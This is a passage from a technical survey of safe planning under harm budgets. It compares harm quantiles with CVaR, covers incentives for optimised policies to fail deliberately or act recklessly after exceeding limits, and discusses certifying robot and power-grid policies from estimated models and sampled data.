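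A hard cap limits the harm in every run. If every run must also reach the goal, the cap admits B, which never does more than 50 units of harm, but rules out A, which may need any number of tries. A cap on harm alone works better, provided the agent can stop when it reaches the cap. If A gives up after ten failed tries, no run does more than 10 units of harm, and only one run in ten billion misses the goal. This assumes that stopping is harmless, which may be true of a delivery robot but not of an aircraft in flight.

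### Averaging the worst runs

The last two rows of the table show conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst 1 − p share of runs. For B at p = 0.95, that share consists of the 3% of runs with accidents and another 2% without, so the average is (3 × 50 + 2 × 0)/5 = 30. In general,

CVaR = Q(p) + E[max(H − Q(p), 0)] / (1 − p).

The second term is the expected harm in excess of the quantile, divided by the violation allowance. Policy A exceeds 2 units in 1% of runs, by 1.11 units on average, so its CVaR is 2 + 0.0111/0.05, or about 2.2.

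CVaR is never below the quantile. Jung and colleagues point out that a limit on CVaR therefore guarantees the percentile limit at the same level, and is stricter. For example, Policy A meets a harm budget of 2 at p = 0.95 but would fail a CVaR limit of 2.

The two measures also treat missed goals differently. Since a missed goal counts as infinite harm, any positive chance of one makes the CVaR infinite at every level below 1. In the corridor with the inescapable hole, "always quick" has a harm quantile of 3 at p = 0.95 and an infinite CVaR. To use CVaR there, a designer has to either give a missed goal a finite score or limit the CVaR of harm alone and require arrival separately. Meggendorfer avoids the problem by assuming that some policy reaches the goal with certainty.

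How hard CVaR is to compute depends on how runs are scored. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study runs whose score depends only on the first target state they reach. The quantile must then be one of the possible scores, so they solve a linear program for each score, which takes polynomial time overall. A designer can limit the average, the quantile and the CVaR together in the same program. The problem becomes NP-hard when there are several kinds of harm, each with its own score.

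Accumulated harm is more difficult because the number of possible totals can be exponential. Meggendorfer's faster algorithm raises a harm budget n step by step. For every state, it records which combinations a policy can achieve of the probability of arriving within n and the expected harm still to come after n. Some policies arrive within n more often but leave the remaining runs with more expected harm, so the algorithm has to keep the whole trade-off. It can stop once n exceeds the best CVaR found so far, because the optimal policy's quantile cannot be higher than that.

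The algorithm's worst-case running time is exponential, and an optimal policy may need exponential memory. But in Meggendorfer's tests, which optimised the average over the worst 10% of runs, the algorithm took 3 seconds on a network protocol with 138,130 states and 221 seconds on a robot navigation problem with 12,796 states. So computing time is not a strong reason to prefer the quantile on known models of this size.

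### The incentive to give up

The violation allowance limits how often an agent fails, whatever the reason. If failure saves time, money or energy, the best policy may be to sometimes fail on purpose.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show this with two actions. The first costs nothing and always fails. The second costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the agent must succeed in at least 25% of runs at the lowest average cost, its best policy is to toss a coin to choose between the two actions. It then succeeds in exactly 25% of runs at an average cost of 0.5, although always taking the second action would succeed in 50%.

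Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot. The robot has to reach a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle. It must succeed with probability 0.6 and use as little drive effort as possible. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes stays near its starting point instead of heading for the target. In the other runs it takes a long, safe route. They compared this with a policy that minimises only the drive effort of successful runs, using 1,000 simulated runs in each of four layouts.

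| Layout | Standard: successful runs | Standard: failed runs | Remedy: successful runs | Remedy: failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 0.96 | 16.23 | 6.85 |
| Simple with slit | 16.23 | 0.68 | 14.31 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 0.72 | 12.63 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 0.73 | 7.04 | 4.10 |

The entries are average costs. Under the standard formulation, failed runs have almost no cost because the robot barely moves. Under the remedy, failed runs are mostly real attempts that went wrong on a risky short cut, and these short cuts lower the cost of successful runs. In the layout with a slit, loosening the standard requirement only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed where it was, without lowering the cost of successful deliveries.

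If the average only left out failed runs, the agent could lower it by turning successes that raise the average into failures. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the optimiser leave out those successes too, but they then don't count towards the required success rate. The agent gains nothing by making such a run fail. In the two-action example, a policy with 25% success and one with 50% are both optimal, so a second optimisation picks the safer one. They found no such ties in the larger problems.

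This works when the cost is battery charge, which hardly matters once a robot has crashed. It should not be used when the cost is harm, because failed runs often do the most harm. A second percentile limit is safer for harm. For example, if the robot must arrive within a generous budget of 100 units in 99% of runs, it can give up in at most 1% of them, however loose the first limit is. A hard cap on harm would not stop the robot from giving up, since a robot that stays at home never reaches the cap.

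### After the budget is spent

Once a run exceeds its harm budget, it has failed the requirement, and further harm makes no difference to that result. If the agent has another objective, such as profit, the requirement then does nothing to stop it from pursuing that objective, however much harm this causes.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, an earlier paper by Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), proves that an optimal policy under a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region needs one extra bit of memory, which records whether the run has left the region. Once it has, the policy only minimises cost. In one simulation, a vehicle that had entered a forbidden area kept driving through it because that was the lowest-cost way to continue.

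Their fishery example has more serious consequences. A manager wants the largest catch over 100 time steps and must keep the stock above 13 units throughout, with probability 0.75. Below 13 units the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. When the risk of a collapse is already high, the optimal policy catches whatever is left. Penalizing every step below the limit, instead of applying a single penalty, does not fix this. The optimal policy then protects the stock for most of the period but fishes it to collapse near the end, when few steps remain to be penalized.

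An agent can also turn reckless shortly before its budget runs out. In Haase and Kiefer's example, an agent that uses 3 of its budget of 5 on the first step has to gamble to have any chance of staying within budget. Gambling raises its expected total from 6 to 6.5 and its worst possible total from 6 to 9.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues consider the formulation suitable when the system starts afresh after each run and a broken constraint no longer matters. That describes a crashed drone better than a robot still moving among people. For the robot, the designer can add a rule that the agent minimises expected further harm once it has exceeded its harm budget. The rule affects only runs that have already failed, so it does not change the probability of meeting the budget. A certificate for the percentile limit does not show whether a policy follows the rule, so an inspector has to check that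 separately.

A CVaR objective still gives the agent a reason to limit harm after a run's cost has passed the quantile. Meggendorfer proves that from then on, the policy can simply minimise the expected remaining cost. A second, higher percentile limit also gives the agent a reason for restraint, but only until the run exceeds that limit too.

### Adding up separate budgets

Suppose two robots follow policy B independently, and each has a certified budget of 0 at p = 0.95. The chance that neither has an accident is 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, which is less than 0.95, so the 0.95 quantile of their combined harm is 50, even though their separate quantiles add up to 0.

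A risk measure is subadditive if the combined figure never exceeds the sum of the separate ones. The quantile is not subadditive, so a firm that knows the quantile of losses at each of its branches cannot add up the figures to get a safe estimate for the whole firm, as *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* explains. An operator with a certificate for each robot in a fleet has the same problem. CVaR is subadditive. Two robots following B each have a CVaR of 30, and the pair has a CVaR of about 51, which is less than the sum of 60.

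Some statisticians think this objection is weaker than it seems. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* cites results showing that, for many heavy-tailed distributions, the quantile is subadditive far enough into the tail. It also notes that a subadditive measure gives banks a reason to merge, perhaps until they are too big to fail. Neither point resolves the problem with policy B, whose large accidents are rare enough to fall just within the allowance.

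The operator can still combine percentile limits by splitting the 5% allowance between the robots. If each robot meets its budget in 97.5% of runs, both do so in at least 95%, even if their accidents are related. At p = 0.975 each robot needs a budget of 50, so the fleet gets a valid but conservative budget of 100, twice the true figure. Hard caps are easier to combine because the operator can add them directly.

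### Reassessing the limit midway

A limit that is acceptable at the start of a run can look unacceptable partway through. Suppose that in one run out of ten, a robot finds its usual route blocked and arrives at a crowded hall. The other nine runs are harmless. Crossing the hall does 50 units of harm with probability 0.3, while a detour always does 1 unit.

| | Cross the hall | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
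| Harm quantile at the start, p = 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm quantile at the hall, p = 0.95 | 50 | 1 |

A planner at the start would choose to cross, because accidents happen in only 3% of all runs, but a planner at the hall would choose the detour. In *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024) call a measure time-inconsistent if it ranks one prospect as less risky than another now and reverses the order later.

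The reversal occurs because the recursion divides the violation allowance among future states. The nine in ten runs that never reach the hall are harmless and use none of the allowance, so the whole 5% goes to the tenth that do. Each of those runs therefore has an allowance of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and a 30% chance of an accident is within that limit. An inspector who applied p = 0.95 afresh at the hall would reject a plan that meets the original limit.

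CVaR favours the detour at both points here, but it is not always consistent. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan whose CVaR is acceptable in every state that can follow the first step but unacceptable at the start. They recommend a nested measure, which applies a risk measure to one step at a time, starting with the last step and carrying each result back to the step before. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (2021) applies such a measure to the total cost of reaching a goal and illustrates it with a rover.

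The result of nesting is hard to interpret. For the plan that crosses the hall, the worst 5% of outcomes at the hall all do 50 units of harm, so the hall receives the value 50. More than 5% of all runs reach the hall, and each of them counts as 50, so the nested figure for the whole plan is also 50. That figure would be the same if every crossing ended in an accident. The plan's ordinary CVaR is 30. Haskell and colleagues report criticism that nested measures can be too conservative and do not match what decision makers mean by acceptable risk.

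Time inconsistency matters little for a certificate that covers whole runs of a fixed policy, because nobody resets the limit partway through. It matters when an operator takes over or the agent replans. The new plan must then take into account the remaining harm budget and the remaining allowance as well as the robot's position. A hard cap avoids this problem because the remaining budget is just the cap minus the harm already done.

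### Putting harm on one scale

Each of these measures needs a score for every step, and adding the scores has to make sense. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money. They imagine a certification agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough to cover the costs the robot may cause, and they define the robot's risk as the size of the deposit. Money is a better measure of repair bills than of injuries or lost privacy. Even with separate totals for different kinds of harm, adding the scores within one kind implies that fifty scratches that score 1 each are as bad as one accident that scores 50.

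A bad outcome can also happen without the agent causing it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a death rate of 20%, so if each death is scored as a harm of 1, the two treatments have the same distribution of harm, and therefore the same percentiles, average and CVaR. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second would have survived untreated.

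Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, here no treatment. The harm of an outcome is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting cases where they would have been no better off as zero. These scores are never negative, so they can serve as costs in a harm budget. A death after the second treatment scores 0.5, the chance that the patient would have lived without treatment, and a death after the first scores 0. The expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second, and the harm quantile at p = 0.95 is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

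The method needs a causal model, because outcome data alone cannot show what would have happened to the same patient under a different action. It also needs a default action to compare against. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging whether a medicine does harm, and standard clinical practice for judging whether a doctor was negligent. Their main analysis covers single decisions, but a total accumulated over many decisions requires a default for each one.

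They also prove that a better way of scoring observed outcomes cannot replace the causal model. Under mild conditions on what the person values, for every objective that averages a score of actions and outcomes, there is some change in the environment that makes the objective favour needlessly harmful actions. This holds even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The probability of staying within a harm budget is an average of this kind, where success scores 1 and failure scores 0. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that maximises this probability for a single decision using observed harm.

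*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) implements a limit on counterfactual harm. In this work, harm occurs when an expert who would have predicted correctly alone predicts incorrectly with the system's help. The user sets the limit, which applies to average harm rather than to a percentile.

The difficulty of scoring harm is also the best argument for a percentile limit. To check a percentile limit with a harm budget of 2, inspectors need to agree only on whether a run did more than 2 units of harm. CVaR requires them to agree on how bad the worst cases are. If one expert scores B's accidents at 50 and another at 500, the CVaR is 30 with the first score and 300 with the second, but the quantile at p = 0.95 is 0 either way.

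Whether a user needs the quantile or CVaR depends on the decision. Jung and colleagues argue that an insurer wants CVaR to set a premium, whereas a maker of self-driving cars needs the quantile to guarantee a probability of accidents. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced the quantile with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. Banks measure their losses in money, so they can average the worst ones without first agreeing on a scale.

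## Guarantees when the environment is estimated from data

Exact computation requires a complete table of transition probabilities. For most real environments, that means estimating the table from observations, and small errors in it can make a certified harm budget too low.

### What a wrong probability does to the budget

Suppose a modeller thinks a quick attempt in the corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 and certifies the policy "always quick" for a budget of 3 at p = 0.99. If the true probability is much lower, the certificate is wrong.

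| True chance that a quick attempt succeeds | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that arrive with at most 3 units of harm | 99.2% | 97.3% | 87.5% |
| Harm quantile at p = 0.99 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The quantile changes in jumps, staying at 3 for any success probability from 0.785 to just below 0.9. The modeller's estimate could therefore be 0.09 too low without affecting the budget, but the certificate fails if the estimate is more than about 0.015 too high.

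Leaving something out of the model can do more damage than getting a number wrong. Suppose a fallen shelf permanently blocks the corridor in 2% of runs, and the model omits this but is exactly right about the other 98%. At most 98% of runs can then reach the far end, so at p = 0.99 the quantile is infinite for every policy, even the careful one.

### How errors add up along a run

A general bound limits how much such errors can change the result. It measures the error in each step by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let e be the largest such distance, over all states and actions, between the true and estimated distributions of the next state.

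Suppose the same policy runs in both the true environment and the model, from the same starting state. While the two runs are in the same state, the policy takes the same action in both, and we can draw the next states jointly so that they differ with probability at most e. The probability that the runs diverge within T steps is at most T · e. If they never diverge, they do the same harm, and either both arrive or neither does. The true probability of arriving within the budget therefore differs from the model's by at most T · e.

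In the corridor, a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 gives e = 0.1, and a budget of 3 allows three quick attempts, so the bound is 0.3. The actual difference is 0.019, because the robot can try again after a failure. The bound is much tighter when a single mistake is fatal. If a robot walks along a ledge for 100 steps and the model omits a 0.0001 chance of falling at each step, the robot falls in 0.995% of runs, and the bound is 1%. At p = 0.99, violations are allowed in 1% of runs, so this error alone uses almost the whole allowance.

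The bound is useful only if T is limited. If every step causes at least c units of harm, a harm limit of r also limits T to r/c, because a longer run would exceed the harm limit. But if some steps cause no harm, the harm limit does not limit T. For example, suppose a robot can wait without causing harm for an automatic door that opens with probability 0.001 each second. According to the model, the robot is certain to get through eventually. If the door is broken, the robot never gets through, although the model's error per step is only 0.001.

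A designer can prevent this by adding harm to the score at every step, but this counts waiting itself as harm. At 0.01 units per second, five minutes of waiting would use up a harm budget of 3. A deadline limits T without changing the harm scores.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

One way to allow for estimation error is to replace each probability with a range. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a model's parameters. A modeller who knows only which values are possible has to assume the worst of them, but one who also has a probability distribution over the values can give a guarantee that holds for most of them.

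When only the possible values of the transition probabilities are known, a common model is the interval MDP, which gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. A robust MDP is more general and allows any set of distributions for the next state. The analysis of both models assumes that an opponent, usually called nature, picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. The only change to the recursion for the harm budget is that it uses the lowest average over next states that any allowed distribution gives, rather than the average under known probabilities.

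Suppose the modeller watches n quick attempts in the corridor and 80% succeed. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 ± √(ln 40 / (2n)) for the success probability.

| Quick attempts observed | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.664 | 0.757 | 0.786 |
| Certified harm budget at p = 0.99 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

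The certified budget falls as data accumulate, although the robot has not changed. Certifying the true quantile, 3, takes about 7,700 attempts because 0.8 is so close to the jump at 0.785.

Many robust methods take the worst case separately for each state and action. This keeps the recursion simple but allows combinations of probabilities that may never occur together. If a wet floor makes only quick steps riskier and a dusty floor makes only slow steps riskier, these methods can still treat both as riskier at once. Badings also studies parametric models, in which several probabilities depend on shared parameters, such as the floor's friction, and so cannot vary independently. The thesis extends interval methods to systems with continuous states, such as drones and docking spacecraft, by constructing a finite interval MDP whose guarantees carry over to the original system.

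### One data set for many policies

The interval in the corridor describes the quick action rather than the policy "always quick", so the same observations can help certify any policy that uses this action. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) turns this idea into a learning method with a guarantee. Its requirement is a chance constraint on discounted harm, so there is no goal to reach.

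The method first converts the harm budget into a finite number of units. Because a run may never end, Lu and Yi cut each one off at a step after which the remaining discounted harm cannot exceed a small reserve. They subtract the reserve from the budget and, because discounted harm is rarely a whole number, divide the rest into equal units, rounding the starting budget down and the harm at each step up. A run that stays within the rounded budget therefore also stays within the true limit. In one experiment, a limit of 0.30 with a reserve of 0.005 and units of 0.0015 becomes a budget of 196 units over 48 steps.

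Rounding can cause a safe policy to be rejected. If a policy's total often lies just below the limit, rounding may push it over, even when the transition probabilities are known exactly.

Next, the method fills in a table with the probability that the run will overspend for each state, number of remaining units and step. Like the exact recursion, it works backwards from the last step, but at each step it uses the distribution that makes overspending most likely within a confidence set around the observed frequencies.

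The confidence set contains every distribution close enough to those frequencies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lu and Yi use the divergence from the observed frequencies to the candidate distribution, which measures how poorly the candidate describes data drawn from those frequencies. A candidate can therefore give some probability to next states that the sample does not contain. In their power-grid experiment, with 5,000 samples for an action, a distribution in the set can give an outcome that never occurred a probability of up to about 0.7%.

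If every confidence set contains the true distribution, the table overestimates the risk of all policies simultaneously. This matters when the learner picks a policy after looking at the data. A model with 30 states and two actions has about a billion policies that fix one action per state. If the learner tested them all on sampled runs and picked the best, it might pick one that did well only by chance. The confidence sets avoid this problem because they only have to be correct for the 60 state-action pairs, however many policies the learner compares.

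The learner then chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose pessimistic risk is low enough, and gives it to the developer with a certificate. If no policy qualifies, it reports "unresolved" and requests more data.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The guarantee compares the chosen policy with the best policy that satisfies the rounded test by a margin of at least ρ. For example, at p = 0.99 and ρ = 0.001, the comparison policy overspends in at most 0.9% of runs, while the chosen policy has to meet only the original limit of 1%.

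With high probability, the chosen policy meets the limit and its reward is within ε of the comparison policy's, provided that the number of sampled transitions is of the order of

|S| · |A| · [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ) ρ²) ].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The term with ε gives the number of samples needed to find a policy with a good reward, and the term with ρ gives the number needed to certify its safety. For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.001, the safety term is 100 × 1,000,000, or 10⁸ samples for each state-action pair. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need 10¹² samples.

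The simpler bound, T · e, would require even more samples. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to runs of roughly 100 steps, so an overall error of 0.001 would require an error per step of 0.00001. Estimating a probability that accurately takes around 10¹⁰ samples. Lu and Yi reduce the number of samples by a factor of 100 by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergence along the run instead. The summed divergence grows in proportion to T, but the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so the overall error grows only with √T.

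There is also a proof that no method can do much better in the worst case. In the hardest example, every state has one action that is slightly safer than the rest. With T ≈ 1/(1 − γ), every action fails with a probability of roughly 1/T per step, but the others fail more often than the safest one by an amount proportional to ρ/T. Telling two such rates apart takes about (1/T) / (ρ/T)² = T/ρ² trials, which is the safety term in the formula.

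This part of the argument requires a limit on the number of steps but not discounting itself, so it also applies to a harm budget with a goal if every step uses at least one unit of the budget. The budget r then replaces 1/(1 − γ), and a budget of 100 at a margin of 0.001 again requires on the order of 10⁸ samples for each state and action.

### The assumptions behind the sample bound

The samples have to come from a source that can start in any state and try any action there as often as needed. A simulator can do this, but a physical robot would have to return to states such as standing on a ledge millions of times. If the samples come from a simulator, the certificate applies to the simulator, and any difference from the real world adds to the error.

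There must also be finitely many states and actions, each action must have only a few possible next states, and the learner must know the cost of every step. A warehouse robot on a grid could meet these conditions, but an agent that acts on camera images or free text would first need its inputs reduced to a manageable number of states.

Finding the best certified policy is a separate problem, and Lu and Yi assume that a planner can solve it. They prove that it is NP-hard even without randomness, by reducing the knapsack problem to it. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a sack. It becomes a planning problem when an agent takes or skips each item in turn, with value as reward and weight as harm. A developer who has already trained a policy can skip this search and fill in the risk table for that policy alone, which requires confidence sets only for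 the actions the policy can take in the states it can reach.

Discounting is the most questionable assumption when the costs represent harm. One of the paper's test problems has a bad state that costs 1 unit, a discount factor of 0.95 and a limit of 0.5. A visit to the bad state at step 13 counts as 0.513, which exceeds the limit, but a visit at step 14 counts as 0.488, so an agent that always entered the bad state at step 14 would have a violation probability of zero.

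### Tests on a power grid and a small model

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery. Each of the 176 states combines the battery's charge, the time of day and electricity demand. The five actions charge or discharge the battery at different rates or leave it idle. Harm is the severity of overloads on the power lines, and its discounted total may exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. The learner chose among 145 simple policies, with 60 independent trials at each sample size.

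| Samples per state and action | Result in 60 trials |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | No policy certified |
| 1,500 | A safe policy certified in 59 trials |
| 3,750 | The best safe policy chosen in 8 trials |
| 4,000 | The best safe policy chosen in 52 trials |
| 5,000 | The best safe policy chosen in all 60 trials |

All 599 policies that the method certified across the sample sizes met the limit under the true model. The method needed far fewer samples than the worst-case theory suggests. With the margin of 0.0035 used here, the formula's safety term is about 540,000 samples per state and action, before constants, because the formula has to cover models in which safe and unsafe actions are almost indistinguishable.

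The comparison learner capped expected harm at 0.045, which guarantees the 15% limit by Markov's inequality. It certified no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer per state and action. With a million, its average reward was 4.455, only 0.2% below the best safe policy's 4.464. In this problem, the probability limit's advantage was therefore mainly that it needed less data.

The difference in reward was larger in the small model with the bad state. With eight million samples per state and action, the method came within 0.1% of the best safe policy's reward, while the learner with the expected-harm cap stayed 11% below it. Every policy that either learner certified was safe. These experiments used violation allowances of 15% and 13%, so they do not show how the method performs at p = 0.99.

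### Percentiles over possible models

Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion applies the percentile to plausible models instead of runs. It selects the policy with the highest value y such that the policy's expected reward is at least y in, say, 95% of the models that fit the data. Within each model, only the average reward over runs matters.

Suppose the modeller is 90% sure that a quick attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise puts the probability at 0.5. At p = 0.99, the harm quantile of "always quick" is 3 in the first model and 7 in the second. A budget that must hold with 95% certainty about the model therefore has to be 7. Averaging the two models instead gives a budget of 4, because the average probability of exceeding it is 0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.0625, or about 0.8%. But the true success probability is the same in every run, so if it is 0.5, the robot exceeds a budget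 of 4 in one run out of 16.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general. Delage and Mannor therefore use an approximation whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(εN), where ε is the share of models in which the policy may fall short of the guarantee and N is the number of observations for the least-observed combination of state and action. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% requires ten times as large an N to keep the same error bound. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approaches the same problem through robust MDPs.

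Another approach is to sample whole environments. Badings develops methods that do this without assuming anything about the distribution of the parameters. The basic argument is short for a single fixed policy. Suppose a developer draws 300 corridors at random from the buildings where the robot will work, calculates the robot's 99% harm quantile in each, and uses the largest as the budget. If this budget were too low for more than 1% of buildings, the chance that all 300 samples missed those buildings would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that in at least 99% of buildings, at least 99% of runs stay within the budget.

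If 2% of the buildings had a permanently blocked corridor, the sample would almost certainly include one, and the largest quantile would be infinite. The argument assumes that the developer can calculate the quantile in every sampled building, and that the sample represents the buildings where the robot will work.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a learner that samples several models of the environment's dynamics that fit the data, and accepts only policies that meet a tightened safety limit in all of them. If one of these models is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe in reality. The number of models required by the proof grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but they find that far fewer are enough in practice. They also tested the method on robotic hardware. The guarantee covers expected harm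 rather than a harm quantile.

### Goals with no time limit

If free steps are possible, more data may not help at all. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves this for requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The paper uses a standard definition of successful learning, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which requires the learner to find an almost optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

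Their counterexample can be pictured as a robot facing two identical buttons. Each press of the right button opens the way to the goal with probability q, and each press of the wrong one drops the robot into a dead end with probability q. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that always presses the right button is certain to reach the goal, and one that always presses the wrong button never does. Until something happens, the robot can only guess which button is which.

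After N presses, the chance that anything has happened is at most 1 − (1 − q)^N. Yang and colleagues show that a learner with an error probability of δ needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − q) presses. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 presses if q is 0.001 and 1.6 million if q is one in a million. Because q can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of presses is always enough. They also prove that a requirement in this language is learnable in the PAC sense exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets it. "Eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the dead end" do not satisfy this condition.

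*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for requirements to stay safe forever. In one of its examples, an agent that repeats a certain action stays safe as long as the action never fails. If the action has any positive probability of failing, repeating it forever leads to failure with certainty, and a different action becomes optimal, even though it has no chance of staying safe in the original model. An arbitrarily small error in the estimate can therefore lead the planner to the worst possible policy.

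The impossibility result no longer applies if the learner knows the smallest nonzero transition probability. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that uses only sampled transitions to find upper and lower bounds on the best probability of reaching a goal. The main obstacle is a group of states in which the agent can stay forever, because the upper bound there may never fall. When the agent has stayed within the same set of states for long enough, the algorithm concludes that the set is probably such a group and treats it separately. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier version of this work requires the user to specify the minimum transition probability.

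In a real environment, that minimum probability may be unknown. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) have the learner guess it, starting at 1/2 and halving the guess at every stage. The permitted error and the chance of failure shrink at the same rate. Once the guess is below the true minimum, every later stage has a valid PAC guarantee, and with probability 1 the learner eventually outputs only optimal policies. But the stage at which this happens depends on the unknown probabilities, so an inspector who stops the training cannot tell whether the learner has reached it.

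### When a harm budget avoids the problem

A stated harm budget avoids these impossibility results if every step adds at least some known amount of harm, because transitions too rare to observe are then also too rare to have much effect within the budget. Suppose each press of a button adds 1 unit of harm and the budget is 100. If q, the chance that a press of the right button opens the way, is one in a million, even the right button works within budget in only 0.01% of runs, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. If q is 0.05, the right button works within budget in 99.4% of runs, and the learner can expect to see a transition after about 20 presses.

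Results on learning to minimise the average cost of reaching a goal also depend on the minimum cost of a step. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) notes that when all costs are positive, the best policy is certain to reach the goal, which may not be true if some steps cost nothing. In *Reaching Goals is Hard* (2022), the number of samples needed in the worst case is inversely proportional to the minimum cost, and the problem may not be learnable if that cost is zero. Adding a small cost of 0.001 units to every step therefore makes learning possible in principle, but it can still take a very large number of samples.

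*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows more generally that an objective is PAC-learnable if a computer can determine its value to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of a run. Discounted rewards qualify, and so does staying within a harm budget when every step uses at least some fixed amount of it.

As with exact computation, checking a stated budget is easier than finding the smallest one. If every step has a minimum cost, a finite sample can confirm a budget of 100, provided the policy meets it with some margin. But deciding whether any finite budget would work requires finding out whether the agent reaches the goal with probability p, however long that takes. If a policy has failed every test so far, its quantile may be infinite or just larger than the budgets tested.

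### What the model leaves out

All these confidence sets contain only distributions over states that are already in the model. The sets that Lu and Yi use allow for a next state that never appeared in the data, but only if the modeller listed it as a possible state. For example, their method can allow for a small chance of falling into an inescapable hole if the hole is on the list, but no amount of data will make it account for a hole that was left off.

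This can go wrong in the blocked corridor. Suppose the modeller observes 100 runs, stops each after ten failed attempts, and estimates a single success probability for quick attempts. In 98 runs the robot gets through after 1.25 attempts on average, and in the two blocked runs it fails ten times. The estimated success probability is then 98 out of about 142 attempts, or 69%. With this estimate, the model gives a harm quantile of 4 at p = 0.99, although the true quantile is infinite. More data of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around 69%.

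Comparing whole runs with the model's predictions can reveal the mistake. A model with a success probability of 0.69 predicts ten failures in a row in about one run in 100,000, but here they occur in two of 100 runs. The modeller can then add a "blocked" state and estimate how often it occurs. This check finds only problems that occur in the recorded runs.

Missing harms are harder to detect this way, because better estimates of where the robot goes next do not correct the harm score of a step. Lu and Yi treat these scores as known, so their confidence sets do not cover errors in them. The modeller could set a range for each score and use its upper end, but only for harms that somebody has thought of.

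Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the structure of the unknown dynamics. They assume that the real environment differs from an initial model by no more than a known limit, and that at least one policy is safe in every environment within that limit. The limit may come from earlier data or experience with a simulator. If it is too small, the real environment may differ from the model by more than the limit, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

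## Experiments that train policies under a percentile constraint

The methods described so far only work when there are few enough states to process one by one. A robot that reads 60 sensor values has too many, so researchers instead train a neural network on sampled runs and adjust it when it does harm too often. In simulation, the trained policies exceed their harm limits in about as many runs as the targets allow, for targets between 2% and 20%. The theorems behind the algorithms do not guarantee these rates, because the experiments do not satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

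### Why a quantile needs its own training method

Most of these experiments use policy gradients. The network gives each action a probability, and the algorithm makes small changes to the network's weights so that actions with better outcomes become more likely. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of each change, but only when the objective is the average of a sum of rewards or harms. The average harm from a state is the harm at the next time step plus the average expected harm from the states that may follow, so the algorithm can evaluate each action separately.

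The harm quantile at the start of a run is not generally the average of the quantiles at the states that can follow. Suppose a robot's first step takes it into one of two rooms with equal probability. The first room is harmless, and in the second, 15% of runs do 50 units of harm and the rest do none. At p = 0.9, the harm quantiles of the two rooms are 0 and 50, which average 25. But only 7.5% of all runs do any harm, so the quantile at the start is 0.

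A quantile can also stay the same while the policy improves. In the corridor, for example, a small rise in the success rate of quick attempts usually leaves the quantile of "always quick" at 3. But the probability of exceeding a given budget changes smoothly, so an algorithm can use it to detect small improvements.

### Earlier algorithms based on CVaR

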